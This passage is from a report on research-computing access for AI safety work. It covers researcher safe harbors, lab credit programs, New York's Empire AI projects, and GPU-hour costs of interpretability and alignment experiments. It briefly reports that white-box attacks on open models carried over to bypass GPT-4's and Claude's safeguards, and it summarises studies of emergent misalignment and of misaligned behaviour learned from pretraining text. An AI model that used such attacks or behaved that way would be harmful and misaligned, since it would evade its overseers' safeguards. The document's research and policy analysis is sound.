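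Testers who have the weights can also retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. Researchers have undone much of a model's safety training by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples. Some companies sell retraining through their APIs, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5, but they restrict what customers can do with it.

Other useful evidence is outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, code, documentation and the results of a company's own tests. An auditor can read most of this without a GPU.

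Black-box testing still has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results describe how the system behaves in practice. An experiment on a Llama model in Buffalo can show what happens inside that model, but it doesn't test the model used in ChatGPT.

Labs have a good reason to guard their weights, because a leak could reveal trade secrets and help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run their own code on a model remotely without copying it, or work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. NDIF, a service at Northeastern University, already runs remote experiments on open-weight models. Doing this with secret weights is harder, because some internal measurements would let a skilled user reconstruct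 the weights.

Two years later, auditors still had far less access than Casper and colleagues wanted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper placed the best current practice at the first level and considered the top two not yet feasible. To reach the second level, auditors would need more non-public information and would have to rely less on the company's word, and a state can't bring about either by buying GPUs.

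### Legal protection and access since 2024

Companies can withdraw even black-box access from safety testers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, noted that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of what safety testers do, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Researchers also risked lawsuits under US laws on computer access and copyright.

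"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts. The evidence came from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, so it shows that account suspensions happened but not how much research they prevented.

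OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety. But almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer had comprehensive protections. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) reported that researchers who found a flaw affecting several companies' models often told only one company, or none. The paper called for a standard report form and a center that would pass reports to everyone affected.

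In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for reporting software flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. But adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programs. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-teaming network, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

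In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious safety risks even when they aren't security vulnerabilities. That is a clear improvement on 2024, when most such programs covered only conventional security. But a bounty rewards findings that the company recognizes as flaws, so it is better suited to a tester who discovers a new attack than to one who spends a year measuring how often a model misleads its users.

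Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their work with outside evaluators, as Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. This helps the organizations the two companies choose, though some testers now get only days with a model before its release.

Governments have mostly obtained access to AI models for their own staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A draft federal bill would give the center $300 million over three years (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). The bill's model testing program would also be voluntary (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and advertises "priority access to top models" when recruiting them.

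Professors don't automatically benefit from any of this and may not even see the results. By September 2026, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid criticism that they had revealed very little about how they test frontier models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

The states have done more to require disclosure than to require access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors, but doesn't require them to give any assessor access. Another California bill, SB 813, would have set up voluntary testing by independent panels. *Bill spotlight* (Axios, 2025) reports that it stalled in 2025 and that its backers planned to try again in 2026 with changes to the legal protection it offered. That protection covered companies that took part but not researchers who tested models without an invitation.

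### Permission from the researcher's own university

A researcher who is granted access to AI by a lab may still lack their employer's permission to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026), a chemist at Yeshiva University, calls the gap between being awarded AI access and being authorized to use it the "authorization gap". Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 access programs on September 19, 2026. Ten met the study's criteria, which included public terms, eligibility for academic or nonprofit researchers, and future or continuing applications. Frontier labs ran six of the ten, and the other four were the NAIRR pilot, the Connecticut AI Alliance's computing program, and credit schemes at Stanford and the University of Toronto.

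Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements, meaning steps that only a university could take and that the eligibility rules didn't mention. There were just three across the ten programs, and nine programs stated at least one condition for applying. The terms were much less complete about what happens after an award:

- Six did not state how long access lasts.
- Seven reported no measure of use or results.
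- Between five and seven did not state who is liable for how people use the access.
- Eight or nine did not establish a clear route from the award to the intended use without further action by the university.

The last figure overstates the problem because it combines definite obstacles with possible and unclear ones. Only one program was coded as having a definite obstacle, and only in one of two rounds of coding. The figure for measures of use may be too favorable, because one of the three programs that passed, OpenAI's free ChatGPT access for academics, relied on general statistics about ChatGPT's use in science rather than results from the program itself. Connecticut also passed, though its terms did not state how long access lasts.

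The study's second part follows one award, a 25-seat workspace that Lavinda received under Anthropic's plan for scientific teams. The receiving university, which the study doesn't name, instructed faculty in its policy to contact the technology office before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information, and what approval this required. The system generated a ticket, but eighteen days later Lavinda had received no answer, no request for documents and no indication of who would decide. The university still hadn't replied when Lavinda published the study.

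This is weak evidence for a general problem. A language model assisted both rounds of coding. The two rounds agreed completely on how long access lasts, but on only five of ten programs about the route from award to use. Cohen's kappa for that second question was 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the programs were American, and their practice may differ from their public terms.

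The workspace is a single case that Lavinda deliberately selected and took part in. The start date of the 18 days comes from Lavinda's own account, and 18 days is not very long for a university office in September, at the start of the school year. The case shows how an award can get stuck, but not how often this happens. The project also wasn't safety research, though a university might well hesitate longer over a plan to attack a company's model than over a plan to use the model to read scientific papers.

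Lavinda's remedy would cost little. Programs would record how many awards are put to use, how long that takes, whether the university has cleared the work, and whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days. They would also state who is responsible for added users and restricted data. Universities would publish who decides whether to clear the work and how soon to expect a decision.

State computers partly avoid this problem. At Empire AI, the university selects the project and sets it up, so the allocation includes approval to use the machine. A professor who also wants to test Claude or ChatGPT may still need separate approval.

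### Credits, computers and grants from other sources

OpenAI offers safety researchers up to $1,000 in API credits. Applicants must currently be affiliated with a research organization or a nonprofit that does research. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants receive their credits about four to six weeks after the review. The credits work only on publicly available models, expire after a year and can't move with a researcher to a new university.

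A thousand dollars would pay for less than half of one pass over the software-engineering benchmark in *EarlyEval* with the most expensive model. At the average price in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, it would buy about 540 agent runs. That is enough for a careful pilot study but not for a broad evaluation of several models, though a researcher can apply again.

Anthropic also gives free API credits for safety and alignment research, but doesn't extend the program to nonpublic or experimental models.

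OpenAI and Anthropic have been more generous to science in general than to safety research. OpenAI's program to give 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT is part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per science project, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*, which is 50 times OpenAI's limit for a safety project. A safety researcher at an eligible university could use the free ChatGPT accounts for coding and reading, but automated evaluations normally require API access.

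For researchers who do need GPUs, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs a free cluster of 256 A100s with a dedicated support team. That is more than half as many GPUs as Empire AI has, although they are older and slower, and CAIS intends them all for safety work. But according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*, the nonprofit accepts new outside applications only from researchers with a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

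Schmidt Sciences' call for research on trustworthy AI closed on May 17, 2026, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Applicants could ask for computing money or time on the funder's machines. Granted AI also lists API credits and help from professional software engineers as available support. The Pythia training runs showed that engineers may matter as much as machines. A state allocation of GPU-hours doesn't come with engineering help, although New York's Secunda fellowships pay for a few people who provide it.

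The largest of these sources was the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and the institute announced 60 winners in February 2026 (UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The £27 million total would average about £450,000 per project, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. In its launch announcement, the UK government also promised up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits.

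In February the UK AI Security Institute said that the next round would open in the summer. Applications are now closed, and the institute describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). The institute also set up a Challenge Fund in 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits, and it considers requests for computing case by case (UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*).

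More than nine in ten applicants to the Alignment Project did not receive a grant, so money for safety research is clearly scarce. But the fund offered salaries, computing and expert advice together, so it is unclear from the number of applications which of these the applicants lacked most.

### Why GPUs still matter

Researchers who use a lab's credits depend on that lab, whereas a developer can't switch off a state university's GPUs because it dislikes a result. OpenAI's safety awardees remain bound by its usage policies, and a researcher whose account OpenAI suspends by mistake has to appeal to OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues also reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at the company helped with admission to its access program. Even the government-led Alignment Project received £5.6 million of its £27 million from OpenAI.

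White-box research on the largest open-weight models needs many GPUs, and its results can apply to closed models too. With a model's weights, software can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. Casper and colleagues noted that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models. The CAIS cluster supported research in which automated attacks bypassed GPT-4's safeguards. Those models are now old, and attacks may transfer less well to their successors, but the example shows that GPUs can help researchers test closed models.

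Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers supports the same conclusion. It provides four months of funding and mentorship, and Anthropic tells applicants that they will mainly use open-source models and public APIs. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. They evidently found plenty to do without routine access to the company's internal models. A professor with 2,000 SUs may not have the funding and experienced mentors that the fellows had.

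How much GPUs help therefore depends on the experiment. A researcher developing a better way to detect deception inside a large open-weight model may mainly lack computing, while one testing a company's own filter may mainly lack access. None of these studies surveyed a broad sample of safety researchers about which shortage had stopped them.

A public compute program could help researchers get access to AI companies' models, as well as providing GPUs. Longpre and colleagues proposed that the companies let universities, nonprofits or NAIRR decide which researchers get protected access. Each organization would approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse through its API keys. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Empire AI's consortium already checks its users' affiliations, so it could do this for New York, but only if the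 companies agreed. Longpre and colleagues warned that companies might accept only a few partners and exclude their critics.

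## What the machines have been used for

Empire AI has run research projects for two years, but neither the consortium nor the state seems to have published how many of them study AI safety. They have released project totals and descriptions of about 20 projects. None of those 20 is clearly safety research, and neither are three papers that acknowledge Empire AI. Both samples are small, and safety researchers could be using the machines without appearing in either.

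### What the project totals count

In early 2025, Empire AI reported that 85 projects were under way on Alpha and that more than 250 researchers had access. The machine was already running at maximum capacity.

HR&A's late 2025 total of 139 projects includes every project since the launch in October 2024, so some of the original 85 had probably finished by then. HR&A also counted more than 500 researchers, including the lead researchers' teams.

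The largest figure, over 300, comes from an August 2026 announcement by Governor Hochul's office and is the number of projects waiting to use Beta. Some may be Alpha projects moving to the newer machine. The announcement also said Alpha had supported "more than 130" projects, the same figure HR&A gave eight months earlier, so that number seems not to have been updated.

A queue of 300 is close to what the consortium planned for, so it does not necessarily indicate a severe shortage. Harrison assumed about 35 projects at each institution, which comes to 315 across the nine shares of computing time. The shortage is probably among researchers whose campuses rejected their proposals, and the 300 may not include them.

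HR&A also broke down the 139 projects by institution. Columbia had 34, Cornell 27, SUNY 22, NYU 16, Rensselaer 14, CUNY 11, Rochester nine and Mount Sinai six. These add up to 139, so no projects are attributed to the Flatiron Institute, even though its parent foundation donated Alpha. If Flatiron's scientists use the machine, their work is missing from the total.

Project totals also count large and small projects equally. HR&A priced one week of computing for Kilian Weinberger's language model project at Cornell at about $22,000. At roughly $4 per GPU-hour, that would be 5,500 GPU-hours, or 33 GPUs running all week, about a third of the original Alpha. (HR&A also gives the week's use as 537,600 "GPU core hours", which can't mean GPU-hours because that many in a week would take 3,200 GPUs.) Rabindra Mandal, a CUNY biologist, told HR&A that even small projects cost about $300 a month on Amazon's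 cloud. By price, Weinberger's project used about 300 times as much computing per week as a project of that size.

### A rule for sorting projects

One workable rule is to sort each project by the main purpose its researchers or their institution state. The categories are safety research, capability research and applications, which use AI on problems in other fields. A project counts as unclear if its description gives both safety and capability aims, or too little detail to classify it.

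The rule excludes methods, funders and possible side effects, which can all mislead. Jeremy Blackburn of Binghamton University, for example, uses Empire AI to identify online hate. Analyzing millions of social media posts would have taken his laboratory more than 20 years, and Empire AI expected to cut that to 10 to 15 weeks. His work counts as an application because the danger comes from what people post, not from an AI system, although technology companies would call it "trust and safety" work.

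Christine Constantinople's neuroscience project at NYU looks more like interpretability. Her group trains neural networks to make decisions as a brain does, partly because researchers can see every artificial neuron and connection. But her project is also an application, because she uses the networks to form ideas about the brain rather than to explain the networks themselves, as an interpretability researcher would.

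### The projects that Empire AI publicizes

In October 2026, Empire AI's research page described eight projects. Seven are applications:

- measuring traffic in New York City (Columbia)
- finding promising drug candidates (Buffalo)
- giving children speech and language therapy (Buffalo)
- simulating chemical reactions on the surfaces of materials (Rochester)
- predicting local floods (CUNY)
- automating work with electron microscope images (Cornell)
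- finding out how genetic variation affects health (Mount Sinai).

In the other project, NYU researchers created the world's largest public dataset of AI-generated conversations and are studying how training on such material affects a language model's performance. Empire AI describes the aim as making AI systems "more capable, reliable and accessible", so this is mainly capability research. A separate safety project could use the same data to study whether unwanted behavior spreads from one model to another.

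Adding the projects from the early 2025 announcement and HR&A's case studies brings the total to 20, if the two descriptions of speech therapy at Buffalo refer to the same work. Eighteen are applications, one is capability research, and Weinberger's is unclear. Ten of the 20 concern health or biology. University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) also mentions surgical tools, farming and financial markets, but doesn't describe individual projects.

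Many of the applications make good use of a large computer. Thomas Grant's team at Buffalo is building a model that predicts how proteins change shape. One round of training takes a day or two on Alpha and would have taken three months with only a few GPUs. At Rensselaer, Pingkun Yan's team used Alpha to analyze 987,000 chest X-rays and 128,000 CT scans.

HR&A placed 52 projects, or 37%, under technology and digital media. Most safety projects would presumably be in that category, so 37% is a rough upper limit on their share. The true share is probably far lower, because the category also covers work such as a Cornell model that helps composers write music.

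### Is a more controllable model a safer one?

Weinberger's project is the hardest to classify. Empire AI's *Controllable Language Models* lists "Safer AI systems" first among the things its computing makes possible for the project. The team is applying diffusion, a step-by-step method common in image generators, to text to build a "regulation knob" for steering a model's output.

This can reasonably be called safety research, because better control over a model's behavior is a central aim of safety work. But a company with no interest in reducing risk would also want this feature for customer service, one of the uses HR&A mentions. HR&A adds that the method keeps the text fluent "without dulling model capabilities", which would make the product more attractive.

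If the controls improved the model's tone but an attacker could easily use them to produce dangerous instructions, the work would have failed as a safety project, though it might have succeeded as a project to build a better writing tool. Neither Empire AI nor HR&A describes a test for this kind of misuse. The one dataset HR&A names is a standard collection of English and German sentences for machine translation, which is useful for measuring the quality of text but not its dangers.

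It remains unclear whether the project counts as safety research, though it is closer to capability research than Empire AI's description suggests. The team could change that by measuring how often the model breaks a rule with the controls on and off, including when someone tries to defeat them.

Under a more generous rule that counted both Weinberger's and Blackburn's projects, safety research would still make up only 10% of the publicized projects, up from zero.

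### Papers that acknowledge Empire AI

Publicity covers only a small fraction of the projects, but papers may describe others. Researchers who use Empire AI tend to thank it in almost identical words, naming New York State, the Simons Foundation and the Secunda Family Foundation, so their papers should be fairly easy to find.

Three papers with this acknowledgment cover different subjects. *Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) applies machine learning to chemistry. *Knot So Simple* (2025) presents an environment for spatial reasoning. Such an environment can help test what an AI system can do, but spatial reasoning isn't dangerous in itself, so the paper fits better under capability research than safety research. Alpha had more than 500 researchers by late 2025, so many other papers must exist, and some may be about safety.

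The third paper is clearly capability research. A language model normally chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word, from its whole vocabulary. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a component that can point to an earlier token and copy it. They trained models with and without the component, in sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, models with the component reached the ordinary models' final training performance 1.25 to 2 times faster. After further training on instructions, they also scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average in tests of math, coding and following instructions.

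Yet Godey and Artzi also used an interpretability method. They looked for induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever token came next then will come next again. They gave each model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how strongly each part attended to the correct token in the first copy. With 128 tokens in total, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads. The new models copied better but had only four, because the added component had taken over much of the copying.

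Godey and Artzi used interpretability methods to explain why their design performs better, not to find a risk. A survey that counted every paper with such methods would still include theirs.

When researchers thank more than one computing center, it is hard to tell how much of the computing was done at each. Godey and Artzi, for example, acknowledge both Empire AI and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Each 1.7-billion-parameter run took about 900 hours of B200 time, while the 61 smallest runs took about 50 hours each on a different Nvidia chip, the GH200. Beta has B200s, and the Swiss center's Alps machine is built largely around GH200s, so the large runs probably took place in Buffalo. If so, the six main ones used about 5,400 GPU-hours, or 10,800 SUs, a little over half of Harrison's average project. This is a guess based on the chips, and few papers give even that much detail.

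### Safety work on other regional machines

There is no sign that AICR in Massachusetts has opened to general applicants, so the state isn't yet a useful comparison. Illinois is more useful because it helps pay for Delta and DeltaAI, two machines at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that researchers elsewhere can use through ACCESS.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a capability research paper, used both. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. The project used eight ACCESS grants, and its researchers credited a member of Delta's support staff with helping them finish on time.

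*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) also used Delta, along with a machine in San Diego. Steering means changing a model's internal activity to change its behavior, and monitoring means checking a model for signs of trouble. The paper is another borderline case because steering could make a model either more honest or just better at a task, but it fits better under safety because monitoring is mainly a safety tool. Its acknowledgments mention federal programs but not Illinois, which helped buy Delta, so a search for papers that thank the state would miss it.

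A clearer example of safety research comes from Germany. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) is about models that learn one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, and then misbehave in unrelated situations. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia supported the research, which used two computing clusters at the University of Bonn. It is unclear whether the state also helped pay for the clusters.

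In Canada, *El Agente Potente* (2026) used Trillium, a supercomputer that the Ontario government helps fund. The paper describes AI agents that run simulations of atoms, which is an application of AI rather than safety research. Someone sorting papers by funder might misclassify it because one of its researchers has a Canadian AI safety award.

| Paper | Machines acknowledged | State or province that helped pay | Category |
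|---|---|---|---|
| Godey and Artzi | Empire AI, Alps | New York | Capability |
| *Knot So Simple* | Empire AI, Delta, Frontera | New York, Illinois | Capability |
| *Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction* | Empire AI, NYU's computers | New York | Application |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* | Delta, DeltaAI, Bridges-2 | Illinois | Capability |
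| *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* | Delta, Expanse | Illinois | Safety (borderline) |
| *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* | Marvin, Bender | North Rhine-Westphalia, for the research | Safety |
| *El Agente Potente* | Trillium | Ontario | Application |

These seven papers are examples, not a random sample, so two out of seven isn't an estimate of safety's share.

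*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports alignment research, which studies how to make a model behave as people intend, done on Isambard-AI, a national machine in the United Kingdom. Its researchers wrote that the work was "made possible only by" the UK AI Security Institute, a safety organization that gave them access to the machine. They also used API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and to have language models grade the results. Their group, Geodesic Research, is funded by philanthropy, and a nonprofit like it couldn't apply to Empire AI without a partner at a member institution.

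### What publicity and papers leave out

A publicist looking for a good story will usually choose a cancer test over a study of a model's internal activity. HR&A selected its ten cases partly for their potential economic impact, which also made safety research less likely to be included. Both records therefore probably understate the amount of safety research.

On the other hand, Empire AI has a strong incentive to publicize safety work. It describes its members as pioneering "safe, equitable, and accessible AI research" and promoted Weinberger's project as a way to make AI safer. If its staff had known of a project that tested models for deception, they would probably have mentioned it. The lack of an example is modest evidence that such projects were rare in the first two years. They may be becoming more common, since Kiran Keshav, Empire AI's research computing director, listed "more trustworthy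 AI systems" among the things Beta would help researchers build.

Papers have different biases. AI researchers often post their results online before a journal accepts them, while medical researchers tend to wait longer, so a search of preprints probably exaggerates AI's share of the work. Papers also appear months after the experiments, and Beta has been fully online only since August. Failed projects may never produce a paper.

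Some researchers don't identify the computers they used. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) has funding ties to Cornell and Rensselaer, both members of Empire AI. The paper's acknowledgments list several funders but no computing system. The researchers may have used a campus cluster, a company's machines or Empire AI.

### The data that would give true shares

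Empire AI already has most of the data needed to measure safety research's share of its computing, because it charges projects for the SUs they use and publishes their titles and abstracts. If it also published the number of SUs each project used, outsiders could classify the projects and add up the SUs used for safety research. Two people should classify the projects separately and publish their disagreements, because the classification of cases like Weinberger's could change the result.

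Allen and Taufer report similar figures for national computing resources. The most research-intensive universities had about 71% of the users, close to their share of the computing time.

For safety research, the share of projects and the share of time could be much further apart. If ten of 300 projects were about safety and each used 2,000 SUs, they would make up 3.3% of the projects but only 0.3% of the two machines' annual capacity. A single large interpretability project could instead make safety's share of time larger than its share of projects. The annual report that New York requires from May 1, 2027 doesn't have to give the hours that each area of research used.

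## How much safety research an allocation can support

Even a small share of Empire AI's computing time could support a lot of safety research, because many safety experiments need little of it. A researcher can use the size of the model and the amount of text it will process to estimate what will fit into Columbia's first grant (up to 2,000 SUs, or 2,000 hours on an Alpha GPU).

### From model size to GPU-hours

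Running a language model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 because, after each pass through the model, the computer works backward to calculate how every parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the pass. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese model, gives the training rule in its usual form, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

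Dividing the operations by what one GPU does in an hour gives the GPU-hours:

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on H100s. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at 40% utilization it does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.

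### Three worked cases

Suppose an interpretability team wants to record the activity of a 70-billion-parameter model while it reads a billion tokens, about as much text as 10,000 books. That takes 2 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 98 H100-hours. On Alpha, this work would use 5% of Columbia's first grant and cost $49 at the full price.

Storing the recording could use more of an allocation than making it. Each layer of Llama 3.1 70B produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, recording one layer for a billion tokens takes 16.4 terabytes, which would use 137 SUs a month at Columbia's published storage rate. All 80 layers would take 1.3 petabytes, about a third of Alpha's storage. Researchers therefore tend to analyze the activity as the model produces it, or save a compressed version. *Circuit Insights* (2025), which used a smaller model, kept only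 the few features active at each token and needed about 12 gigabytes per layer for 24 million tokens.

Training a model from scratch takes far more compute. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens takes 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10²² operations. That is about 29,500 H100-hours, nearly 15 times the size of a first grant at Columbia. It is also 4% of the 700,000 SUs that one institution receives in a year, and 64 of Alpha's GPUs could finish it in 19 days. A university could easily supply this much compute if its committee chose to, but a new project's first grant would not cover it.

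For the largest open-weight models, memory becomes a limit before computing speed does. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter needs a terabyte of memory. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model would have to be split across two servers. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes, enough for the weights but not much else. On Beta, eight B200s would hold the model with almost half a terabyte to spare, and a full rack could hold about a dozen copies.

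Eight Beta GPUs use 16 SUs an hour, so the first grant would last 125 hours. That is enough for a good deal of work if the team has already tested its code on a smaller model. Models this large usually activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, which limits the computation needed. If 40 billion were active, processing a billion tokens would take fewer operations than in the 70-billion-parameter case.

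### How well the rules work

For training, the rule works well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an alignment study, reports about 6,300 GPU-hours for training a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, and the rule gives 6,320. A close match is expected because the study used GH200s, whose GPUs belong to the same generation as the H100, and its utilization was 39% to 42%.

Other projects were somewhat less efficient. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) used 32 H100s for six to seven days to train each version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, or 4,600 to 5,400 GPU-hours, compared with an estimate of 4,300. Training the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on six trillion tokens took 234,475 GPU-hours, according to Morrison, Smith and Strubell's *The Hidden Cost of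 Thinking* (2026). That is about 39,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which implies utilization of about 30%. Because this is about a third more than the 29,500 in the worked case, a cautious applicant would ask for 40,000.

For running models, the rule gives only a lower limit on GPU time. The 24-million-token recording in *Circuit Insights* took about five hours on an A100. If the model was the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, which seems likely from the analysis tools used, the rule gives about 15 minutes. Some of the difference comes from running the tools that compress the activity and from writing the results to disk. If the 70-billion-parameter recording also took 20 times as long as the rule predicts, it would use up the whole first grant. It would probably take less time than that, because large models use a GPU more efficiently than small ones, but the risk is a good reason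 to time a short trial before applying.

Evaluations are also slower than the rule suggests, because the model has to write answers as well as read questions. It can read many tokens at once but writes each answer one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of the writing time fetching parameters from memory. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) measured 1,521 tokens per second when an 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote 512 texts at once on an A100, or about 8% utilization, a fifth of the usual assumption. For larger models, the paper assumed that speed falls in proportion to size.

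On that assumption, a 70-billion-parameter model generates about 174 tokens per second. Suppose a tester asks it 2,000 questions, ten times each, and the answers average 10,000 tokens, which is typical of a model that reasons at length. The test would take about 320 A100-hours. So a fairly thorough evaluation of an open-weight model fits into the first grant, though a test with dozens of steps per task might not.

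### Two studies and their costs

*Activation Oracles* (2025), an interpretability paper, used very little computing. It trained language models to explain the internal activity of other language models. A researcher can give the trained model, called an oracle, some of the numbers recorded inside a target model and ask about them in ordinary English, instead of building a separate probe for every question.

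Each oracle started as a copy of its target. The team recorded activity from three layers of the target, a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and trained the oracle on about a million short examples, or 65 million tokens. They trained only a small set of added parameters. An oracle could then examine retrained versions of the target without any further training of its own, which could help an auditor find out what the retraining changed.

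Training the oracle took 10 H100-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 H200-hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. The training rule predicts about 2 and 19 hours, so both runs took almost five times the estimate, probably in part because short examples use a GPU inefficiently. Even so, training the larger oracle would use only 90 SUs on Alpha. Another oracle was trained for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, but outsiders couldn't repeat that work with any number of SUs because they don't have the model's weights.

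Models learn from text that includes a lot of discussion of AI, much of it about AI systems that turn against people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether training on this text makes a model more likely to behave that way. Answering this question requires training models from scratch, because a finished model has already been affected by everything in its training data.

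Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying how much of the training data discussed well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behavior noticeably more common, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models useful assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

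Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours for 550 billion tokens, compared with the rule's estimate of about 16,000. Harrison's planning also uses 20,000 as the size of an average Empire AI project. But the experiment needs at least three models: one with extra documents about misaligned AI, one with extra documents about aligned AI, and one with neither. Three would use about 60,000 SUs, or 9% of an institution's yearly share. A campus committee could approve that much for one or two safety projects a year, but probably not for ten.

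### The cost of experiments that don't appear in the paper

A published GPU count often covers only the experiments that the researchers reported. In a survey by Hao and colleagues, some authors said they had used additional GPUs for experiments that they left out of the final paper.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the computing it used. The study tested the standard measures for comparing sparse autoencoders, and two performed so badly that Chanin advises against using them. One problem was that both could give an autoencoder a worse score the longer it trained. The reported experiments used roughly 700 to 850 H100-hours, including 500 to 650 for repeated tests of partly trained autoencoders. Chanin estimates that the whole project used two to three times as much as the reported experiments, which would be about 1,400 to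 2,600 hours.

Other safety papers show smaller but substantial overheads. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared five ways of training safe behavior into three models, with three repeats of each. These 45 runs took 450 to 600 GPU-hours, and the whole project took 800 to 1,000. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) used about 20 GPU-days (480 GPU-hours), including preliminary work. *No Safe Dose* (2026), which studied how unsafe training images affect image generators, used about 3,400 H100-hours and 2,900 hours on GB200s, the type of GPU in Beta. More than half of the GB200 time went to labeling images.

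The table treats an hour on any older GPU as one SU and an hour on a GB200 as two.

| Study | GPU-hours | First grants of 2,000 SUs |
|---|---|---|
| *Activation Oracles*, 70-billion-parameter model | 90 | 0.05 |
| *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, all experiments | 180–220 | 0.1 |
| *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, whole project | About 480 | 0.24 |
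| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, whole project | 800–1,000 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Chanin, whole project | About 1,400–2,600 | 0.7–1.3 |
| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, one model | 4,600–5,400 | 2.3–2.7 |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, one 3-billion-parameter model | 6,300 | 3.2 |
| *No Safe Dose*, all experiments | 6,300 | 4.6 |
| Tice and colleagues, one model | About 20,000 | 10 |

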